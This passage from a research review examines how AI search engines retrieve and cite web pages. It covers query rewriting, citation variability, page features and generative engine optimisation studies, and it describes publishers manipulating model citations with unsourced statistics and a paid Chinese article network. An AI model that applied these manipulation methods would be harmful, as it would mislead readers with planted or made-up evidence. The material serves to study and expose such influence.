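| Cited pages | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |

Thinking mode ran about eight times as many searches as GPT-5.5 Instant and found about three times as many candidate pages, but it cited only slightly more pages. The comparison is rough because OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking before the researchers had run all 80 questions on them. The counts of cited pages also include some supporting pages that ChatGPT groups under a citation but may not display.

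ChatGPT almost never searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.2 Instant did so in 5.5% of answers, and the other settings never did. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) reports how GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrote questions about American home internet service. The model split each question into about four searches and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of the searches, and 28% named a brand the user had not mentioned. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed closer to the question. It ran about three searches per question, phrased them as questions, and rarely added a year or a brand.

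The added words may come from earlier in the conversation. Amani and colleagues found that in the first round of searches, ChatGPT and Claude took new keywords mainly from the conversation history and less from the user's latest message. Two people who type the same question about aspartame could get different searches if one has just been asking about cancer and the other about weight loss. This effect doesn't show up in studies where each question is asked in a new chat.

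In Thinking mode, later searches become narrower. Jiang and colleagues counted 4,077 searches after the first round, and only 13 repeated an earlier one. The share limited to a named website with the "site:" command rose from 25.1% in the first round to 54.7% in later rounds, and the share with a phrase in quotation marks rose from 1.0% to 22.7%. If the results for "aspartame cancer evidence" mention an IARC evaluation, for example, the model might then search IARC's website for it.

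This should help with contested questions, since the model can go straight to an official assessment once it knows one exists. Thinking mode also searched in several rounds for 85% of questions that called for analysis, compared with 11% of simple factual ones. But Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the extra rounds led to better sources. A "site:" search also covers only the website the model has chosen, so it could just as easily keep the model on a poor source it chose early.

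In the donated conversations, Grok averaged 4.6 searches per prompt and ChatGPT 3.1, and both usually sent several at once. Claude averaged 1.8 and sent them one at a time. The number of pages returned per prompt ranged from about 14 for DeepSeek to 43 for ChatGPT. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in ChatGPT's and Grok's results, while programming sites were prominent in Claude's. Part of that difference is probably due to what Claude's users ask about.

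### The same question brings back different pages

Jiang and colleagues ran each of their 80 questions 20 times on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. On GPT-5.5, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. The average Jaccard similarity between the candidate lists of two runs was 0.29, which means that two lists of 20 pages would share about nine. Websites were somewhat more stable than pages, with a similarity of 0.40, because different runs often found different pages on the same site.

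The rewritten searches vary even more than the cited pages. When Chen and Koudas sent the same question to GPT-5.4 nano twice on the same day, the two sets of searches had an average similarity of 0.027, compared with 0.15 for the cited pages.

Most of this variation is chance, and little comes from changes on the web. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* reports that the sets of websites ChatGPT cited had a similarity of 0.30 between repeats on a single occasion and 0.28 between different days. AI Overviews were steadier. When the researchers sent Google the same search twice on one day, about two-thirds of the pages cited the first time appeared again, a similarity of about 0.5 if the lists are equally long.

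One answer is therefore weak evidence about which sources an engine uses for a question. If the IARC evaluation is missing from three answers in a row, ChatGPT might still cite it in more than half of its answers, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%. Repeated runs also may not all use the same model. ChatGPT silently switched models in two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, after 14 and 16 runs.

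### Google and the API as stand-ins for ChatGPT

Researchers often study ChatGPT through OpenAI's API or assume that it cites whatever ranks well on Google. To test both approaches, Jiang and colleagues ran each question through the API 20 times and collected up to five pages of Google results for it. They then compared these with all the pages that ChatGPT cited in any of its 20 runs. The table shows how much of what GPT-5.5 Instant cited also appeared in the API runs and in the Google results.

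| Stand-in | Share of cited pages found | Share of cited websites found |
|---|---|---|
| Google results | 6.4% | 22.8% |
| Pages the API cited | 13.0% | 23.9% |
| All candidate pages from the API | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Google results and API candidates combined | 26.2% | 48.7% |

Even combined, the two missed almost three-quarters of the pages and half of the websites. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT cites a particular toxicology paper has to query ChatGPT directly.

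Chen and Koudas found an even smaller overlap with Google. When they ran the OpenAI model's own rewritten searches on Google, 97% of the pages the model had retrieved did not appear in the top 50 results for any of them. About half of the websites those pages belong to did appear in the top 50. Of the pages Gemini cited, 93% were missing, even though Gemini uses Google Search. A high rank on Google is therefore a poor predictor of whether these models will find a page, at least on commercial questions.

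### From candidate pages to citations

Datasets differ on how many of the pages an engine cites appear in its recorded search results. In Chen and Koudas's data, all 22,315 pages that the OpenAI model cited were in the list of sources its searches returned. In Amani and colleagues' donated ChatGPT conversations, about 95% of the cited pages were. In the captures behind *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, almost none of ChatGPT's cited pages appeared among the search results that its web version exposed.

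The most likely reason is that these lists record different things. The web version may show the results of only one search among several. The API's list is much longer, averaging 26 pages for every 3 cited, so it looks like a list of candidates for citation. But OpenAI decides what goes into it, and if it adds every cited page, the 100% match is automatic. Amani and colleagues attribute the 5% of links in the donated conversations to the model's memory.

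AI search engines cite only a minority of the pages their searches return. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of these pages, Claude 20% and DeepSeek 34%. Some of the uncited pages may still have shaped the answer. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

To find out what distinguishes cited candidates from uncited ones, Jiang and colleagues used a measure called AUC (area under the curve). Take one cited and one uncited candidate at random, and compare them on some score, such as the length of the text. AUC is the probability that the cited one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

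$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{cited}}>s_{\text{uncited}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{cited}}=s_{\text{uncited}})$$

The AUC is 0.5 for a score unrelated to citation and 1 for a score that perfectly separates cited from uncited pages. Suppose two cited pages score 15 and 4, and three uncited pages score 10, 3 and 1. The cited page scores higher in five of the six cited-uncited pairs (all except 4 and 10), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

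The best single predictor was recurrence, or how often a page turned up in the other runs of the same question. For each run, the researchers used the other 19 to predict which of that run's candidates ChatGPT would cite. The AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.62 on GPT-5.3 and 0.65 on GPT-5.5, and it was higher for websites (0.67 and 0.71). ChatGPT was therefore somewhat more likely to cite pages that it found repeatedly.

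The length of a page's snippet, the extract returned with the search results, was almost as informative, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.63. On GPT-5.5, 16.9% of cited pages had a snippet of at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of uncited ones. A long snippet may contain enough to support a claim by itself, but long snippets may also just be typical of certain websites. Publication date made no clear difference.

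Jiang and colleagues also compared candidates that ChatGPT had labelled as ordinary search results, news items or academic sources. On GPT-5.5, academic candidates were the most likely to be cited in at least one run, at 49.2%. On GPT-5.3, news items were the most likely, at 52.0%. This suggests that GPT-5.5 doesn't pass over academic pages once it has found them. However, the study used 80 general questions and doesn't report results for disputed topics separately.

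#### Does a higher position cause more citations?

Pages near the top of the results get more citations, but the studies disagree about how many more. In Jiang and colleagues' data, position predicted citation with an AUC of 0.56 on GPT-5.3 and 0.62 on GPT-5.5, and ChatGPT still cited about a fifth of the pages below fifteenth place. Chen and Koudas found a much steeper fall, with GPT-5.4 nano citing 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list, 12.2% in places 6 to 10 and 3.5% in places 11 to 20. The studies used different models and products, and Jiang and colleagues defined citation more broadly, which would also raise their figure for lower places.

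Neither pattern shows that position itself affects citation, because search tools put the most relevant pages first. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested the effect of position separately from relevance. They had a GPT-5.4 agent answer everyday questions with a search tool, and it cited 85.1% of first-place pages and 42.8% of fifth-place pages. They then chose pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, swapped their positions and had the model write the answer again, with everything else unchanged. The higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main test but did not raise it in a second test on separate data.

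In a similar experiment on the smaller models, Chen and Koudas showed each model eight sources in eight different orders. OpenAI's model cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini cited it about equally often in any position. Position can therefore matter for some models, but top-ranked pages probably get much of their advantage from matching the search better.

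#### Popular sites among the candidates

Amani and colleagues found that all four chatbots cited pages from more popular sites than those in their search results as a whole, according to the Tranco traffic ranking. The researchers call these sites more authoritative, but Tranco measures only traffic. Popular sites may also have ranked higher in the search results, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

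### Why a page is retrieved at all

Companies that sell GEO services often advise publishers to add frequently asked questions, a summary box or markup (code that labels a page's contents for machines). To see whether pages with these features get more citations, Chen and Koudas tracked two sets of commercial questions for 90 days in the summer of 2026, one about home internet service and the other about software that architects and builders use to write proposals. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, queried through their APIs, produced 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

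In a simple comparison of all the pages about home internet, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, and pages with markup had 7.5% more. This seems to support the advice, but popular websites use these features more often. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

A made-up example with two websites shows how this can mislead:

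| | Pages with an FAQ block | Citations per page | Pages without one | Citations per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known website | 80 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Obscure website | 20 | 2 | 80 | 3 |
| Both together | 100 | 8.4 | 100 | 4.6 |

On each website, pages with an FAQ block get one fewer citation than pages without one. When we combine the websites, the pages with an FAQ block seem to get almost twice as many, because most of them are on the well-known site. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

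Chen and Koudas avoided the problem by comparing each page only with other pages on the same website:

$$y_{pw}=\alpha_w+\mathbf{x}_{pw}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}+\varepsilon_{pw}$$

Here $y_{pw}$ is the number of citations of page $p$ on website $w$, on a logarithmic scale. The term $\alpha_w$ is the website's average level, which accounts for its reputation and anything else its pages share. The vector $\mathbf{x}_{pw}$ lists the page's features, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ gives the effect of each one, and $\varepsilon_{pw}$ is what remains unexplained. With this method, the difference for FAQ blocks changed from +18.1% to −3.4%, and the difference for markup changed from +7.5% to −5.3%. Neither result is distinguishable from zero, so the features seem to have no effect on citations.

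Pages did get more citations when their text closely matched the questions. The researchers measured how close in meaning each page's best-matching paragraph was to any of the 651 questions about home internet. A page that scored one standard deviation higher than another on the same website had 15.5% more citations. A better-matching title was associated with 14.1% more citations overall, but with no difference for ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT rewrites the question before it searches.

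Together, the page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website. Pages with many citations on odd-numbered days also had many on even-numbered days, so the rest of the variation wasn't mostly noise. Chen and Koudas then sent the questions about home internet through the APIs another 13 times and recorded which pages each search returned. How often a page was returned and how often it was in the top five explained 32% of the variation, with a confidence interval from 24% to 42%. In the software market, retrieval explained 30% and page features explained 10%, but there were fewer pages, so the difference could be due to chance.

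The 32% is easy to overinterpret. A page has to be retrieved before the model can cite it, so some connection was bound to appear. The search tool also chooses pages partly by their content, so retrieval and content aren't competing explanations. The result shows that whether a page gets cited is mostly decided at the search stage, but not why the search tool ranks one page above another. A page's rank was only weakly correlated with its similarity in meaning to the rewritten searches (0.20), and even less with its similarity in wording (0.08), so most of the ranking depends on things that outsiders can't see.

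How ChatGPT's citations are distributed among a website's pages also changes over time. Citations from one two-week period accounted for 40% of the variation between a website's pages in the next two weeks, but only 14% in the two weeks that came ten weeks later.

To measure the influence of the models' existing knowledge, the researchers asked them, without search, which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. When OpenAI's model had named a brand for a question, it included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. Websites it had named also ranked higher in its search results, and it was more likely to cite them than other websites at the same rank. The same could happen with scientific bodies, though nobody has tested this on scientific questions. A model that associates aspartame with IARC may search for IARC by name, while a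 less famous research group would have to turn up in a general search.

#### The study of two million citations

Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions about page features. Their company, Discovered Labs, tracks how brands appear in AI answers. They collected about two million citations by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and AI Overviews on questions written for 19 business-software companies, and examined about 10,000 of the cited pages. The strongest page-level predictor was again how well the text matched the questions, this time measured by shared words. Among pages on the same website, one standard deviation more overlap went with roughly 30% more citations, while FAQ blocks, markup and page speed had little or no effect.

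Page speed shows how unreliable comparisons across websites can be. Faster pages had fewer citations in Moore and Dunne's pooled data but more in Chen and Koudas's. Both differences largely disappeared when pages were compared with others on the same website.

The two studies differ less than they seem to on how much the website itself matters. Moore and Dunne write that most of the variation in citations lies between websites, whereas Chen and Koudas found that only 13% does, with the other 87% between pages of the same site. But in Moore and Dunne's data, the website alone explained 32% of the variation, and more than half remained unexplained even with every feature included. They also scored each website using the citations its own pages had received, which makes websites look more predictive than they would be on new data. When applied to the following month, their model explained less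 than 2% of the variation.

### AI Overviews and pages outside the search results

Google doesn't reveal the searches behind an AI Overview, so researchers compare its citations with the ordinary results for the user's query. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli (2026) found that overviews on health questions cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results and relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results. The pages cited in Agnoli's sample scored lower than ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria, but Xu and colleagues rated the cited websites as more credible than those on the first page. Agnoli studied only health questions, while Xu and colleagues studied trending searches on all subjects.

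In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether overviews favour AI-written text, using queries on subjects where bad information can do harm, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics. AI-generated pages received more citations than human-written ones at the same rank in the search results. The difference came mainly from cited pages that weren't in those results. Labelling a page as AI-generated or human-written is never certain, because its text doesn't prove who or what wrote it.

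Google probably finds these outside pages in more than one way. It says AI Overviews may run several related searches on subtopics, which it calls query fan-out. Some pages that are missing from the results for the user's query may rank well for one of these searches. Google also says its models look for more supporting pages while writing the response. If so, some links may lead to pages Google found to back up a sentence, not pages the sentence came from. On a disputed question, this could make an answer look better supported than it is, because a search for support will often find some even when the evidence as a whole is against the claim.

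### What this could mean for research papers

The evidence on page features comes from questions about broadband and business software, so applying it to research papers is an inference. If engines mostly find pages whose text is close in meaning to their searches, a paper may be at a disadvantage before the model evaluates its quality. For the search "does aspartame cause cancer", a health website's article called "Does aspartame cause cancer?" would be a much closer match than a hypothetical paper called "Non-nutritive sweetener intake and incidence of hepatocellular carcinoma in a prospective cohort", even if the paper were exactly what the reader needed. The paper's abstract may not help much if it is mostly about hazard ratios and follow-up times.

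*ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well search systems find papers that could inspire new research, offers some support for this. The relevant papers often used different vocabulary from the research question, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the question or write imaginary abstracts to search with. In one of the paper's examples, the original question found a relevant paper that the rewritten searches missed in their top 100 results. But the searches covered only a collection of papers, so they don't show how a paper would rank against health websites and company blogs.

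The disadvantage may also be small, for three reasons. A search tool that compares meanings can connect "cancer" with "carcinoma". The best-matching paragraph in Chen and Koudas's pages was typically almost halfway down, so an open-access paper might match through a plain sentence in its discussion section, though a paywalled paper could match only through its abstract. A model in Thinking mode could also search a journal's website directly once it had found that a study existed.

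If the inference is right, research goes uncited mainly because the searches don't find it, and less because the model selects other pages instead. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 readily cited academic candidates, which fits that explanation.

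## How publishers try to get cited

Publishers were trying to influence search engines long before they wrote answers. By one estimate, at least 80% of web pages use some search engine optimisation. Much of it is harmless, since a clear title helps readers as well as search engines. It becomes a problem on contested technical questions if it lifts pages with weak evidence above pages with good evidence.

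### Optimised pages in ordinary search

The best evidence from ordinary search concerns product reviews. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when readers follow them to a shop.

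In searches for reviews, affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages Google returned and 42% of those from Bing. For the same searches, the figure was 18% on ChatNoir, a simple research search engine that ranks pages by their text alone. ChatNoir is a fairer baseline than a large sample of the web, where 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. Comparing with the web sample exaggerates the problem, because searches for reviews naturally return a larger share of reviews than the web as a whole contains.

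On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and simpler, more repetitive text. These trends are very consistent across millions of results but too weak to predict any one page's rank. They also don't prove that SEO caused the ranking.

Google's ranking updates removed many spam sites, but affiliate pages slowly regained ground between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues also noticed magazines running low-quality review sections alongside their main content. Google now has a policy against "parasite SEO", in which a publisher uses an established website's reputation to rank pages that have little to do with the site. Google defends the policy against a European Commission investigation in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*.

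Few pages about technical disputes earn a commission on each sale, so the percentages don't carry over. A study of medical websites by Schultheiß and colleagues, which Bevendorff and colleagues summarise, is closer to the subject. It found that the more optimised a page was, the less expertise users saw in it. This finding concerns only readers' impressions, and the pages may have been accurate.

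### Rewriting pages for a language model

Publishers use search engine optimisation (SEO) to influence the search stage. The first experiments on generative engine optimisation (GEO) tested ways to influence the next stage, when the model writes an answer from pages it already has.

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) tested nine ways of rewriting web pages. For each of 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer with citations, using the top five Google results. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and GPT-3.5 answered again with the other four unchanged. Three of the methods added quotations, statistics or references to credible sources. The other six made the text more fluent, simpler or more authoritative, or added technical terms, unusual words or keywords from the question.

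Their basic measure of visibility is a page's share of the words in the answer:

$$V(c)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_c}|s|/n_s}{\sum_{s\in S}|s|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of all sentences in the answer, $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite page $c$, $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, and $n_s$ is the number of pages that $s$ cites. Suppose a 100-word answer has a 20-word sentence that cites only page $c$ and a 30-word sentence that cites page $c$ and two others. The page gets credit for 20 words from the first sentence and 10 from the second, so its visibility is 30%. The main version of the measure also gives less weight to later sentences.

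The chosen page scored 19.3% without rewriting, close to the 20% it would get if all five pages shared the answer equally. Adding quotations worked best, raising the score to 27.2%. This gain of 8 percentage points, a 41% relative increase, is the source of the often-repeated claim that GEO can raise visibility by 40%. Adding keywords, an old SEO technique, lowered the score to 17.7%.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Perplexity on 200 questions and found gains of up to 22% on the same measure. But they uploaded the pages as files and had Perplexity answer only from them, so they didn't test whether its search would have found the pages.

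Some of these rewrites change a page's evidence as well as its style. In one of the paper's examples, on the question "Should robots replace humans in the workforce?", the rewriting model added a claim that the involvement of robots had risen 70% over the last decade. The example shows no source for the number, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Adding statistics worked best on debates, matters of opinion, and questions about law and government. If that holds for newer models, a page on a disputed question could gain space in the answer by including a precise figure that nobody has checked.

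### Why a later test found almost no effect

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same rewrites and two new methods, one that combined the earlier rewrites and one that put a summary at the top of the page. It used more than 1,900 queries, some asking for product recommendations and others for information. The information queries included 142 debate questions, with passages from websites on both sides. The study recorded how early the answer cited a page instead of counting words.

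Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and all three involved product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked. The table compares the two studies' results for the same rewrites. In the last two columns, a positive number means the answer cited the page earlier.

| Change to the page | Change in visibility (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Places gained, general web questions (Puerto and colleagues) | Places gained, debate questions (Puerto and colleagues) |
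|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations added | +41% | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Statistics added | +31% | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| More fluent text | +28% | +0.03 | +0.32 |
| References added | +27% | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| More authoritative tone | +10% | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Page moved to the top of the model's input | not tested | +0.87 | +1.54 |

Both studies fixed the set of pages instead of letting the engine search. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), this is the standard way to compare GEO methods.

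Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference to the measure used. If an answer still cites a page third after the page is rewritten, but quotes three sentences from it instead of one, the page's share of the words has tripled and its position hasn't changed. They also say that the gains in the earlier study disappear once position counts, but the published scores don't support this. Pages with added quotations scored 27.8 on words alone and 27.2 after the adjustment for position, both far above the scores of unmodified pages. But the adjusted score still depends mostly on the number of words, so both studies could be right about what they measured. They also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

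On a contested question, the share of an answer's words based on each source may matter more to the reader than the order of citations. An AI search engine can cite a regulator first and still base most of its answer on a manufacturer's account.

Puerto and colleagues base their claim that ordinary SEO still works better than rewriting on the last row of the table. They simulated successful SEO by moving a page to the top of the model's input, so the result shows the effect of a top rank but not how easily a publisher can get one. The measure may also overstate this effect, because a model that works through its input in order will cite the first page early. Selvam and Ghosh, who swapped pages that supported the same fact, found a much smaller and less consistent effect of position. Still, the conclusion that retrieval matters more than page design agrees with Chen and Koudas's findings on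 FAQ blocks and markup.

### When rivals use the same methods

Gains shrink when competitors adopt the same method. In the product tests, Puerto and colleagues increased the number of rewritten pages from one to all ten, and the average benefit fell towards zero. This is partly because, if an answer cites the same pages as before, one page can only move up if another moves down.

Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rewrote all five pages at once. Adding references raised the visibility of the page ranked fifth on Google by 115% and lowered that of the page ranked first by 30%. They present this as a benefit to small websites, which struggle to rank well on Google. On a technical question, though, the same change could make a supplement seller's page more visible and a food-safety authority's less.

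The gains also cancel out only if everyone competes to be cited. If public agencies and journals don't, a company in a technical dispute might keep an advantage over them that it would soon lose against other companies. None of these experiments tested a case where only one side competes.

Newer methods appear to be stronger. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product page for each, the original and one rewritten with each method. The most effective method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text in response to a model's rankings. ChatGPT ranked the CORE version first for 76% of the brands, Grok for 68% and Gemini for 66%, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

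Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to AI search. The researchers gave the chatbots the addresses of the pages, so the chatbots didn't have to find them. They had also used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the CORE texts. Claude, which received the texts directly, usually ranked the CORE version last, so a text tuned to rank well with some models can rank poorly with another.

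Kong and colleagues also checked whether the numbers in the rewritten descriptions matched the product's specifications. Their checking system flagged all 80 texts from the "add statistics" method, but only 6 of the 320 from the other four methods. This result is more worrying than the rankings for a technical dispute, because a made-up number can be mistaken for evidence.

### A paid network in China

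The experiments changed one page at a time, but a company can also pay for hundreds of articles on websites that AI search engines already use. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped a network of accounts that publishes such articles on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai.

Each article looks ordinary, so the researchers needed a confirmed starting point. They invented a company and paid a GEO firm to promote it, which revealed two of the firm's accounts. They collected the names of other clients from those accounts' articles, searched the platforms for these names, and repeated the process with each account they added to the network. They added an account if it promoted several clients, shared article titles with other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

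This led to 3,755 accounts. A person checked a sample without seeing the signals and found that 92% of the accounts the rule had accepted belonged to the network. The researchers then analysed 1,985 accounts in detail and counted 466,357 promotional articles. That total is less certain, because only 11% of the articles name a known client in the title, and software classified most of the others.

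These accounts have few followers (the median on Bilibili is 9), so their articles can reach people only through search engines and AI assistants. Many of the articles are ranked lists that answer a shopper's question and put the client first. In the main group of Bilibili accounts, such lists rose from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

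In October 2026, the researchers asked nine AI assistants the kinds of questions that the articles target. The table shows what percentage of the cited pages the researchers could trace to the network. The first percentage counts only pages by known accounts, the second adds likely copies on other websites, and the third also adds every page that names the client, including genuine news coverage.

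| Assistant | Pages by network accounts | With likely copies | With all pages naming the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
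| All nine | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

ChatGPT cites the network only in the broadest count, which includes independent articles, so there is no good evidence that ChatGPT drew on the network. The evidence that Wenxin did is much stronger. Wenxin cites many pages from Baijiahao, and Baidu owns both. All these figures come from nine questions chosen because the network targets them, so the network's share of citations on other questions is probably far smaller.

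In one campaign, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles since 2024 naming the client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles call the brand the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. How often they named a client was unrelated to how many articles it had bought. The researchers had no measurements from before the campaigns, so they couldn't tell how many of the mentions the articles had caused.

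Most of the clients sell ordinary consumer goods, but 17% of the articles for smaller clients promote health products, and some make technical claims. According to one cited page, a brand of quercetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, has a "lung-clearing effect" 87% ahead of its competitors. Other articles are about which liver-support tablets are best. That question assumes the tablets work, which is what a technical dispute would be about, so an assistant can answer it without looking for a clinical trial.

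The network also makes it harder to judge agreement between sources, because its articles often reappear on another platform within an hour. Checking each sentence against its citation wouldn't reveal this problem, because the cited pages do support the answer.

### Cited pages written by AI

Language models have made it much cheaper to publish many pages on one subject. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how many cited pages are AI-written, using 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited. A detector called Pangram classified about 16% of the extracted pages as AI-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

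The detector's errors probably make 16% an underestimate. It flagged none of 200 texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would account for only a small part of the 16%. The detector also missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the real share would be about 23%. That correction is rough, because people may have written some of the 105 articles, and many of the cited pages aren't news.

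The share was highest for health questions, at about 16%, and lowest for politics, at about 11%, though these figures count some pages more than once. The health questions covered vaccines, supplements and drug interactions, so they are closer to technical disputes than anything in the shopping studies.

AI-written pages may be accurate, but the study didn't check. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, where an author may have used a model only to polish the English. Most, however, were on obscure websites, and the 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them. Readers can't easily find out who is responsible for such pages, and none of the 200 flagged pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos examined disclosed the use of AI.

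### Pages that anyone can publish

An AI search engine's exposure to these efforts depends partly on which kinds of website it cites. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) sorted cited websites by how hard it would be for an outsider to place a text there. Social platforms and self-published sites were the easiest, news organisations were harder, and universities and governments were the hardest. The study used 3,861 answers about the positions of American and Japanese political parties, collected in May 2026.

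GPT-5 took at most 0.1% of its citations from the easiest group. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9% on American parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones. The study measured only exposure. It didn't check for planted pages or test whether one would have changed an answer.

The study put the parties' own websites in a separate category, since a party is the best source on its own position. That reasoning doesn't apply to technical disputes. A pesticide manufacturer is the best source on what it claims about its product, but not on whether the product is safe. The study also rates ordinary companies' websites as moderately hard to get content onto, which is reasonable for outsiders, but a company can publish whatever it likes on its own site. A low score for exposure to outsiders therefore doesn't mean that an engine is protected from influence by interested parties.

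#### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has warned that the network gets false claims into chatbots' answers by publishing in bulk. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply that Tang and colleagues cite, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to data voids rather than manipulation. A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever there is.

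If AI search engines cite a network's pages because there are so many of them, a network that publishes more should be cited more often, even on subjects with plenty of good sources. If they cite the pages because few good sources cover the subject, they should stop once reliable pages are available.

The Chinese data fit the second prediction somewhat better. Tang and colleagues found no link between the number of articles and mentions. They also asked the assistants whether particular clients were reliable, and 9 of the 50 answers cited at least one network article defending the client. Yet 19 of the 25 answers about a stock-advice company mentioned its regulatory penalty, so the defensive articles did not keep the penalty out of most answers. This is only one company, and a commercial network may not behave like a political one.

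A company can publish a safety page on the day it launches a product, while an independent study may take years. Until one is published, an AI search engine asked about a disputed technical question may have little to cite except the company and its critics.

A publisher can also create a gap by inventing a term. Nobody outside the bicycle campaign had much reason to write about "one king and four queens", so a search for the phrase would mostly return the campaign's own articles. A company could do the same by making up a name for an ingredient or for its own safety standard. A search for the ingredient's new name might never return research that uses its scientific name.

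## How models weigh sources that disagree

Even when a publisher's page reaches the model, the answer may not follow it, because another page may say the opposite. How the model chooses between them is hard to study in a live AI search engine, since the pages change from one run to the next. Researchers therefore pick the pages themselves, give them to a model and record which position its answer supports.

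### How ConflictingQA works

ConflictingQA, by Wan and colleagues, was the first experiment of this kind to use contested questions and real web pages. GPT-4 wrote the yes-or-no questions in 191 categories, from oncology to ufology. GPT-3.5 then turned each question into two opposing statements. "Is aspartame safe?", for example, became "Aspartame is safe. Aspartame isn't harmful." and "Aspartame is harmful. Aspartame isn't safe." The researchers searched Google for each statement and kept the top 20 results.

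A search for "aspartame is safe" also finds pages that call it dangerous, so the researchers couldn't tell which side a page was on from the search alone. They had GPT-4 and Claude Instant each label the pages by side, and discarded any page on which the two models disagreed. From each remaining page they kept only the passage closest in meaning to the question, and they dropped pages without a close match. The set for testing Meta's Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

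In each trial, the model received one passage for yes and one for no, without a website name, address or date. It had to answer yes or no from the two passages alone. A passage's win rate is the share of trials in which the model sided with it. For a passage $p$ that supports yes on question $q$:

$$\mathrm{WR}(p,q)=\frac{1}{|N_q|}\sum_{n\in N_q}\mathbb{1}\left[f(p,n,q)=\text{yes}\right]$$

Here $N_q$ is the set of passages that support the answer "no", and $f(p,n,q)$ is the model's answer after reading $p$ and $n$. The term in the sum is 1 if that answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Because the order of the passages can affect the answer, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They calculated win rates only for passages with at least five opposing passages.

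Take the Medical News Today passage, which supports yes on "Is aspartame linked to cancer?", and suppose it meets five passages that support no. These answers are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Opposing passage | Answer with the "yes" passage first | Answer with the "yes" passage second |
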